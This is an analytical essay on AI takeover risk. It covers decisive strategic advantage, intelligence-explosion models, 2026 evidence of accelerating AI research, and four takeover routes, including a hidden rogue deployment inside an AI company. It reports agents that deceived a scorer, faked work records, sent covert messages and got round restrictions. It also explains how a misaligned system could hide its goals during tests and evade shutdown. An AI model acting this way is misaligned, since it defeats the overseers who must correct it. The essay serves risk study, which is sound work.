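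The definition also requires the leader to overcome all its opponents together. If strength were simply resources multiplied by effectiveness, a project that controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources and used them 64 times as effectively as everyone else would have 64 units of strength, while the rest of the world would have 99. With 2 per cent of the resources, it would have 128 against 98. A large advantage in effectiveness therefore matters most for projects that already have substantial resources or can acquire them quickly.

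### When growth accelerates

With steady growth, the ratio between leader and rival stays the same, so a lead that isn't decisive now won't become decisive over time. If growth accelerates, the ratio increases and the lead can become decisive. Suppose the leader's first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the rival goes through the same stages six months later.

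| Months since the start | Leader's doublings | Rival's doublings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 21 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 1.75 | 4.8 |
| 23.25 | 5 | 1.875 | 8.7 |

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects AI systems that improve AI to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Even if the rival is never more than six months behind, the gap widens because those six months come to contain far more progress.

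If this pattern continued, the leader's capability would become infinite at 24 months. Nobody expects that to happen. Ord points out that each round of improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time, because someone has to design, train and test the next system. However large the improvement in each round, only a finite number of rounds can fit into two years unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which he thinks highly unlikely.

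However, even with a fixed generation time, capability can grow faster than any exponential if each round brings a larger proportional improvement than the last. Ord considers this the default form of explosive growth. The ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's would still rise.

Growth must also stop eventually. If the leader reached a ceiling and the rival kept advancing, the rival would catch up six months later. A temporary lead can therefore be decisive only if the leader uses it in time, perhaps by preventing the rival from catching up.

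### Returns to research

An intelligence explosion would produce this kind of acceleration, because better AI would speed up the research that leads to still better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The paper focuses on software because developers can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

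Recent models of this process use an equation from the economics of innovation:

rate of improvement in A = δ × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, R is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as the easy ones run out.

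Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

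For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research labour but makes further progress about 1.4 times as hard, so the growth rate rises by about 41 per cent. If β is 1.5 instead, the growth rate falls by about 29 per cent with each doubling, even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used this threshold in a 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI first automates AI research, with a central estimate of 1.2, and assumed that it would fall as software approached its limits. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that such automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

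The range for r extends well below 1, so the model doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also finds the evidence inconclusive, but concludes that returns to software research may be high enough for explosive growth and that developers should prepare for it.

Tadepalli objects that in models of this kind, many weak researchers can substitute for a brilliant one. Such a model implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

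Capability and efficiency must both improve quickly enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Each has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both margins of error are wide and extend below 1. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. The result depended most on how fast efficiency improves. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

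### The case against an explosion

Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the power-seeking theorems, makes a broader argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will improve faster and faster until it is far more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim needs unusually strong evidence because sustained accelerating growth is rare.

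One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. By one estimate, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also argues that research can only go as fast as its slowest essential part, and that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. For example, computing power has increased exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess and Go programs have risen by roughly the same amount each year.

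The threshold model already includes the difficulty of finding ideas, so that point affects the value of r but doesn't show that the model is wrong. Thorstad's point about the growth of intelligence is a more serious objection. Davidson and Houlden model an explosion in efficiency, which provides more AI labour. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. But he thinks the labour model may understate what would happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

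Thorstad's case is strongest against predictions of almost unlimited growth. Step 4 requires less growth than that, because a short burst of acceleration could give one project a decisive lead even if growth then levelled off.

### Slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasted only days, the first project to begin it could finish before any other started. Bostrom thought a single project would probably gain a decisive advantage in that case, but probably not if takeoff lasted decades.

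The AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted a slower takeoff in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. His main reason was that before anyone builds an AI system capable of transforming the world, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that is already extremely useful. Companies will invest heavily in these earlier systems and use them widely, so when the first very powerful system arrives, others will already be almost as good.

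Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting project AI 2027, replied in 2019 that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. Christiano's slow takeoff is slow only compared with one lasting days. At today's growth of about 3 per cent a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. If it doubled in four years, one year would bring as much growth as about six years do now. A lead of a year or so could then matter as much as a much longer lead has in the past. Kokotajlo also thought the leading project could extend its lead by keeping its discoveries secret.

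Kokotajlo's reply shows that a slow takeoff doesn't by itself prevent a decisive advantage, but not that one is likely. If the economy doubles in a year and power grows at the same rate as output, a one-year lead makes a project only twice as powerful as it would otherwise be, and it would still face everyone else's resources. A company that keeps its best systems secret also gives up the revenue it would need to buy more chips. If Christiano's picture is right, a single project is less likely to gain a decisive advantage, but many systems could still hold one together.

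### Measurements from 2026

AI is already speeding up AI research at some companies. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying this at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined index of benchmark scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

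At that pace, Anthropic makes almost 23 months of progress at the old rate each year. If a rival were still moving at the old rate, Anthropic's lead would grow by almost 11 months of the rival's progress each year. So acceleration at one company can lengthen its lead as well as let it make more progress in each month of that lead.

But the estimate is uncertain. METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, and between 1.1 and 2.9 times with other choices of method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, because the evidence could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check some of the main reasons for the conclusion.

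The data also allow other readings. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's progress jumped once with the Mythos models and has since been about 1.63 times as fast as before. This would still be an acceleration, but a single jump is weaker evidence about future growth than a steady increase in speed would be.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour it would take to double the rate of progress. Some progress comes from more computing power, so to double the overall rate through better algorithms, researchers would have to find improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. They also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by a factor of roughly four to nine. Cotra raises this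 to about ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

She emphasises how large that increase is, and warns that simply extending the trend would bring superintelligence within a year. But in her calculation, ten times the labour only doubles the rate of progress, because other limits restrain research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

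OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss. This measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any further training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents the record and proposes that developers use the measure to compare their progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

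This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems. Two broad indices of capability show no comparable break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the gap between loss and these indices to differences in how much models benefit from producing longer answers.

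The faster fall may also have come from OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, using computing power it already had. If so, the recent rate won't last.

There is fairly strong evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic, but only weak evidence that it will compound. None of these measurements shows that any project is close to a decisive advantage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

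### Assuming the conclusion

Some critics object that people who invoke a decisive strategic advantage assume what they should prove. Anything with the power to take over the world, they argue, is dangerous if it has bad goals. Even a violent hermit would be an existential threat if he had a decisive strategic advantage, but this is no reason to worry about hermits.

The objection is right about any argument that simply assumes the advantage. To avoid it, a defender must start with claims that people can test separately, such as how fast AI is improving, how far behind the rivals are, and what resources the system can access. The defender must then argue that these claims, if true, would lead to world domination.

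Defenders of the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity needn't predict its every move, but they must show that it would start from a position it could win. They often say that people can't predict how it would win because it would find plans nobody else could. In the same way, a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. That confidence depends on knowing that skill decides chess games and that the grandmaster starts with a full set of pieces, since even a grandmaster can't win with only a king.

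### Nuclear deterrence

A state with much better AI might still be unable to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could respond to an attack by destroying the attacker's cities. Rendall and colleagues describe ways AI might prevent such retaliation, such as finding the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could defeat these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

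Fearon's argument is a strong reason to doubt that a few months' lead would let one country conquer another, but it is weaker when applied to a misaligned AI. Deterrence requires an opponent that fears retaliation and a target to retaliate against. An AI might not care about any city, and its copies might run in several countries, including the one that would have to retaliate. Governments would also have to recognise the threat in time, and they would be reluctant to start a nuclear war over any one of many small gains in influence. However, an AI that still depended on power stations and chip factories would have a reason to avoid a war that destroyed them.

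Rivals might also try to stop a project before its advantage became decisive. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, would attack the other to stop what looked like harmless research. But they think a government might take that risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in the other country, just as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A project would therefore have to gain a decisive advantage before its rivals understood what was happening, or survive their attempts to stop it.

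### Theft, chips and experiments

Rivals can also shorten a lead by copying. Soviet spies obtained details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed its design. Rendall and colleagues cite researchers who think espionage could make any lead in AI short-lived too.

In the lead-time formula, a successful theft reduces L to the age of the stolen system. If capability doubles every year, a month-old copy is about 6 per cent less capable than the leader's current system. If capability doubles every month, the copy is half as capable. Theft is therefore least effective when growth is fastest. The thief also needs enough chips to run the copy. A stolen misaligned system would still have the wrong values, so the theft could reduce one project's lead without making people any safer.

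Physical limits are a more serious obstacle. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, and he acknowledges that too little for either could prevent an explosion. Outside AI research, someone still has to build and test new machines. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have much effect. A new weapon would need factories, materials and trials, which take time to arrange and are hard to hide.

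These limits would slow some routes to power much more than others. Breaking into computers and persuading people require little new equipment, so a system might gain a lot of power in these ways before it could build anything. The limits also affect who would hold an advantage. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an explosion based on software alone to concentrate power in one company or country, and one that also depended on better chips and more factories to spread power across many countries and industries. An AI project that needs more physical resources also gives more people the chance to refuse to supply it.

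### An advantage held jointly

Most of these objections concern one project getting ahead of the rest. But many AI systems could hold a decisive advantage jointly, meaning that they could take control against all opposition by acting together, even if none could do so alone. Suppose AI systems from ten developers run most of the world's factories, computer networks and weapons. Each could be too weak to defeat the other nine, while the ten together could easily defeat the people who depend on them.

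A group of AI systems would have to cooperate to hold a decisive advantage. This might be easy for copies of one model with the same goals. OpenAI's agents cooperated during the Hugging Face attack, although they were all trying to pass the same test. Systems with different goals would need to trust one another enough to divide the gains, and people could try to win some of them over. If strong enough systems sided with people, the others would no longer hold a decisive advantage.

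A joint advantage requires AI systems as a group to become much stronger than people, which could happen gradually and in full view, even if no developer is months ahead of another. The spread of AI technology offers less protection against this kind of advantage because, while it prevents any one project from dominating the others, it also increases the number of capable systems that might cooperate against people.

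## How a misaligned system could gain control

AI systems would probably not have a decisive advantage when first switched on. For a while, people could still inspect them, retrain them and shut them down. A misaligned system would have to get through this period before it could take control, and the simplest way would be to behave well.

### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the name "treacherous turn" to the point when a system that behaved well while it was weak starts acting on different goals because it is now strong enough to do so. Its goals need not have changed. Similarly, a spy in a government ministry may do excellent work for ten years because it gets him promoted to a post with access to secrets.

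If a weak AI system with the wrong goals reveals them, its developers will retrain it or stop using it. If it is helpful, they will run more copies of it and give it more access. It therefore has a reason to act just as a system with good goals would, if it understands its situation and cares about what happens later.

The same reasoning affects when a system would try to take control. Suppose a system wants only to take control, and an attempt would have a 20 per cent chance of success today and 60 per cent in a year. If the system is sure it will still be running in a year with the same goals, it should wait. But if it thinks its developers are more than two-thirds likely to replace or retrain it by then, it should try now. Companies replace their models often, so some misaligned systems may have reason to try early, even if they will probably fail. A system that expected its successors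 to share its goals would have more reason to wait.

Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a system is safe if a dangerous system would hide its goals until it could act on them. Suppose developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has dangerous goals, and the model then passes five independent tests that a safe model would always pass. If a dangerous model would fail each test half the time, the chance that the model is dangerous falls below 1 per cent. If a dangerous model would recognise the tests and pass each of them 99 times in 100, the same five passes reduce the chance only to about 19 per cent.

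Tests can still catch systems that are careless or unaware of being tested, but are least informative about the systems best able to plan a takeover.

Bostrom also describes how people might come to trust AI too much. While AI systems are weak, most of their accidents come from poor judgement, so smarter systems cause fewer accidents. After seeing this for years, companies and regulators may conclude that smarter systems are generally safer. Their evidence would be accurate, but it would only show that smarter systems make fewer mistakes, not that they have the right goals.

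### Whether deception would show up early

Many people doubt that AI could go straight from never deceiving anyone to deceiving everyone. Children lie badly for years before they lie well, and weaker AI models should likewise make clumsy attempts at deception. Developers could study these attempts and correct the problem before any system became dangerous.

Events in 2026 support the first half of this objection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and they left plenty of evidence. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and ways around their restrictions. It also reports that researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used for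 unauthorised messages.

The second part of the objection, that developers would notice and correct the problem, has less support. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident only after it became public. According to Franzen, researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to an attack in May on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, but the news came out only in September.

Early deception is also a useful warning only if developers remove its cause. If they penalise every lie they detect, the model may stop lying, or it may learn to tell only lies they can't detect. Both outcomes produce the same clean test results. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, found that the agents had faked part of the record of their work in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. She noted that the agents were not trying very hard to fool human investigators, and she was not sure people would get another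 warning as clear.

The objection makes a treacherous turn unlikely if it requires AI systems to behave perfectly until the day they attack. It is less effective against a version in which people know their AI systems sometimes cheat and lie, keep using them because they are so useful, and overlook a serious plot among many minor offences. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky predicts scattered incidents of this kind. He compares the situation to a revolution, where there are usually some warning signs, but people can go from obeying a government to fighting it very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

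### Takeover by a superintelligence

Bostrom's account of a takeover has four phases:

1. Researchers build an AI system and do most of the work of improving it.
2. The system becomes better at AI research than they are, and rapidly improves itself.
3. It prepares in secret, pretending to cooperate while it gathers resources.
4. It becomes strong enough to do without secrecy and acts openly.

This account depends on the system having superhuman ability from the second phase onwards. By the end of that phase, it has what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". It can outplan and manipulate people, break into their computers, make money and invent weapons that would defeat their armies. If its self-improvement stalled at about human level, a single system would have no obvious way to reach the last phase. This route is therefore less plausible if an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

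Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* likewise assumes that AI is far more capable than humans and that people have too little time to react. The scenario in his and Soares's 2025 book starts with a weaker system. A company called Galvanic trains a reasoning model, Sable, and sets it to work on mathematics problems. Sable forms plans that Galvanic doesn't notice, copies itself outside the company, gathers money and recruits human helpers. It then causes a pandemic, which leaves the survivors more dependent on AI and robots. Sable becomes superintelligent only near the end, when it no longer needs anyone's help.

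For most of this story, Sable succeeds through speed, copying and secrecy, but it also has some unusual advantages. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video retelling of the story, points out that Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words, which the most powerful models of the time did not do. This makes its plans much harder for people to read than plans written in English. Claude Mythos 5.2's improved ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning is a step in this direction.

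Yudkowsky and Soares also give Sable no rival of equal ability, which they defend on the book's website as partly a matter of realism. This removes one of the more likely ways the plot could fail, since another company's AI might detect Sable's activities and report them. In other respects, they made the story harder for Sable than they think reality would be. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They think Galvanic could just as plausibly have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible and produced a superintelligence almost immediately.

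They are confident because they think AI won't stay near human level for long. MIRI points out that in about a year, AI went from never winning a match against even the weakest professional Go players to never losing one against the best. It adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. However, Go lends itself to fast progress because a program can play millions of practice games and immediately learn who won each one, whereas nobody can practise taking over the world this way.

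### Takeover by numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people, if there were enough of them. Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level model could then run a huge number of copies. He assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that each copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the same amount of computing would pay for:

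10<sup>30</sup> / (10<sup>14</sup> × 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 300 million copies, each running for a year

That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each one.

The estimated number of copies depends heavily on the size of the training run. If training took a thousandth as much computing and each copy needed a tenth as much, the estimate would be about 3 million copies. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025.

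AI copies could make up for being outnumbered by working faster than people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei projects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much mental work as 50 million people. Amodei acknowledges that the copies would still have to wait for laboratory experiments, deliveries and slow software.

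Karnofsky assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another, and argues only about whether they could win. In his account, they mostly behave well while companies create more of them and put them to work throughout the economy. To survive once people turn against them, they need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. Human allies might own it, or the systems might secretly use a company's servers while appearing to work for the company.

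Keeping the number of copies small would not remove the danger. Karnofsky repeats the researcher Carl Shulman's description of a world with few copies as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Plenty of computing power would be unused, and one escaped system with a few human helpers could rent it to run more copies of itself.

### Takeover through an AI company

In Cotra's account, published on Planned Obsolescence in August 2026, AI agents set up a hidden group of copies on the computers of the company that builds them. She calls this a rogue deployment. The group recruits newer and more capable models as the company produces them, and weakens the systems meant to detect it. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the group controls the company and the development of future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend completely on these models, which could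 use that dependence to seize power by force.

The agents that begin this process need numbers, persistence and access, but not superhuman ability. Later stages require more capable successors, which the company supplies. The early agents would need these newer models to share their aims and join in, so they would face their own version of the alignment problem. Similar training might make this easier by giving successive models similar bad habits.

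| Account | Who starts the takeover | How they gain strength | Where it needs superhuman ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | One system that improves itself | Secret preparation after an intelligence explosion | From the second phase onwards |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One model that spreads outside its company | Money, helpers and people's growing dependence | Mainly near the end |
| Karnofsky | A huge population of roughly human-level copies | Work throughout the economy, then a safe base | Nowhere, if there are enough copies and they coordinate |
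| Cotra | Agents hidden inside an AI company | Control of the company and its newer models | In the later stages |

Cotra's post is best known for the remark that the Hugging Face attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was placing the attack on a scale from the typical publicly known case of reward hacking six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or look up the answers, to a takeover that begins with the AI company. She judged that the attack was more than halfway along this scale, considering the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how deceptive they were, and how ambitious and long-term their aims were. She was not giving a probability of takeover, and she did not mean that the agents had half the power they would need.

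She thought another jump of this size could motivate agents to try very hard to maintain a rogue deployment. She also expected that the most advanced agents would be able to establish one within six months, by about the end of February 2027. This forecast covered the first stage of her sequence, not the takeover itself.

Progress toward a takeover has no natural unit of measurement. Someone who thinks the hardest part is defeating armies or running chip factories would say that the attack made almost no progress. The agents' aims were also short-term. They were trying to pass a test, and an agent with that goal has no obvious use for a hidden deployment once the test is over. But some of their projects continued after the individual agents working on them had stopped, which is part of why Cotra was alarmed.

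### Amodei's warning about the internet

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. Franzen quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control. Amodei thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

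Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to hijack computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage between about March and September 2027, though he did not predict that they would. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that this danger would arise unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. Damage on that scale would be less than 1 per cent of the world's annual output. It would be a disaster, but not an existential catastrophe unless the agents used the hijacked computers to gain more lasting power.

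Several security experts thought even the botnet was far-fetched. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify calls taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, says an ordinary botnet costs its owners little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power. A company can cut off access to its models. Attackers can avoid this by using freely downloadable models, but they still have to pay for computers.

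John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that today's smartest models need massive data centres, and that very few places could host them (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). He would find fears of an AI internet takeover more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could copy itself onto other systems. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, replies that an agent could rent computers from a cloud provider, whose staff might not know what they were hosting.

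Thickstun's objection is strong against a swarm that must spread to computers across the internet, but weak against Cotra's route, because her agents stay in the data centres built to run them. A botnet also wouldn't have to occupy every computer to do great harm. In 2024, one faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. But nobody gained power from that outage, and disrupting the internet is much easier than using it to govern people.

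Other sceptics blame the companies. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, attributes the Hugging Face attack to negligence. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told the Associated Press that the security was extremely lax and that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do".

Better security would have made the attack harder. But if Misra is right about the training, the company had trained its agents to do something it did not want, which is what worries people about misalignment. People also can't rely on future companies being careful, because Cotra's route requires only one leading company to overlook what its agents are doing.

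### Electricity, chips and people

All four routes depend at first on electricity and chips that people supply. A system that attacked humanity too early could lose its electricity within hours, though it would lose its chips more slowly. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, about half would still work after six and a half years. Within that time, it would have to learn to run the mines, factories and power stations needed to make new ones.

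Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI could use human infrastructure until it had built its own. For example, it could take control of existing machines and use existing robots to build better robot factories. This explains where a superintelligence would begin, but not how it would keep millions of people working until then. This is hardest for a system that has to fight people openly before it can replace them.

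A misaligned system can gain control more easily if people don't recognize the danger. In Karnofsky's account, AI systems can pay people who don't know whom they are working for. In Cotra's, a company keeps buying chips and electricity because it thinks its AI is serving it well. A system's dependence on people protects them only if they discover the danger and enough of them refuse to help it.

### Physical force

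To take control, a misaligned system would also have to overcome anyone who resisted. Karnofsky thinks AI systems could be dangerous even without bodies. He asks readers to imagine a rapidly growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, as numerous as humanity, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. They could hire helpers, operate machines remotely and bargain with governments.

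Human helpers are unreliable because they can change their minds, confess or go to prison. Even governments have this problem. The 1991 Soviet coup collapsed in three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. An AI system that relied on people to use force would face the same risk of refusal.

Existing weapons are hard to seize. In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, concluded that AI could not at the time cause the use of nuclear weapons because the command systems had strict safeguards, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). They warned that this could change if governments gave AI a part in nuclear decisions or if AI gained unauthorised access. In RAND's biological attack scenario, humans still oversaw and carried out the attack.

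These findings are good evidence against a takeover by force in the near future, but they don't rule out the last stage of Cotra's sequence, in which armed forces already depend on AI.

### Detection and shutdown

The most direct countermeasure is to switch the systems off. Karnofsky accepts that if everyone knew what the AI systems were planning, people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers are. His scenario works only if the systems avoid this until they have a safe base. Governments might then hesitate to attack the base, as they hesitate to attack many small countries that could hurt them.

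People have had mixed success at noticing trouble. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the July attack only after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The response was stronger. Franzen reports that Amodei promised outside safety evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access within hours. Outsiders with that access would make the route Cotra describes harder, since they have less reason than the company to ignore bad news.

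The decision to shut AI systems down would also be hard once they managed hospitals, payments and electricity grids. A government would have to weigh a threat it wasn't sure about against certain harm to everyone who relied on the systems, and the shutdown could cause the kind of disruption it was trying to prevent.

### As robots and delegation spread

Robots would weaken two of these protections. If robots could maintain power stations and build chips, an AI system would no longer need human workers, and if they could fight, it would no longer need soldiers who might refuse orders. Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview with Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans."

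Delegating work to AI systems would make shutting them down more disruptive and detecting misbehaviour less reliable, especially if AI systems took over monitoring other AI systems. Building more data centres would also weaken Thickstun's objection, because more places could host a powerful model.

Some obstacles would shrink more slowly. Even with robots, building factories and running experiments would take time, and AI systems with different goals would still have to cooperate. Defenders would have better AI too, although this would help only if their own systems were aligned with them.

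People have more control over some routes to an AI takeover than others. The routes that Karnofsky and Cotra describe become much easier if companies and governments choose to hand over factories, weapons and oversight to AI. They would make those choices before any system was strong enough to force them to. Bostrom's superintelligence depends less on such choices. If an intelligence explosion can produce a system with the engineering ability he describes, that system could invent many of the machines that people had declined to give it.

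## Why one misaligned project could be enough

Most accounts of AI takeover begin inside a single company. Other companies and governments would probably also have capable AI systems at that point, and some of those systems might be safe. There are four arguments that one misaligned project could still cause a catastrophe. They have different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

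### The first winner

Nobody else may be able to correct one project's mistakes if that project gains a decisive advantage first, its AI is misaligned, and the AI uses the advantage to stop others from catching up. In that case, a safe system that another company finishes six months later would come too late.

*AGI and World Government*, a short note from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might grow into a de facto world government. If that project were misaligned, it might not need force to keep its lead. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) suggests that it could use political manoeuvring to merge with its rivals, or drive them out of business with better products.

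The argument depends heavily on its first premise, and the measurements from 2026 don't show any project close to a decisive advantage.

### The least careful project

Even if no project is far ahead of the rest, everyone's safety could depend on the least careful one. This could happen if several projects can each build a dangerous system, each has some chance of failing catastrophically, and nobody can contain a failure once it happens.

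Suppose ten projects each have a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten projects avoid one is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 40 per cent. If the failures are perfectly correlated, meaning that the same flaw affects all ten projects or none, the chance of at least one is 5 per cent.

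Real projects would fall somewhere in between. AI companies train their models on much of the same human writing, read the same research and hire each other's staff, so a training method that gives one company's models bad goals may do the same to another's. In the discussion Kokotajlo started, the AI researcher Abram Demski remarks that even hundreds of leading companies would use similar methods and data. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident fit this view, since models from two competing companies often attacked people after saying that an attack would harm them. If a flaw common to all ten projects accounted for about half of each one's 5 per cent risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 25 per cent.

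Correlation therefore seems to make people safer, but only because the calculation assumes that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the healthy projects could instead contain the failed ones whenever they were in the majority, a catastrophe would require at least five failures.

| | Independent failures | Perfectly correlated failures |
|---|---|---|
| One failure is enough | 40% | 5% |
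| At least five must fail | 0.006% | 5% |

With containment, independence is a great advantage and correlation is dangerous, because a flaw common to every project leaves nobody to help.

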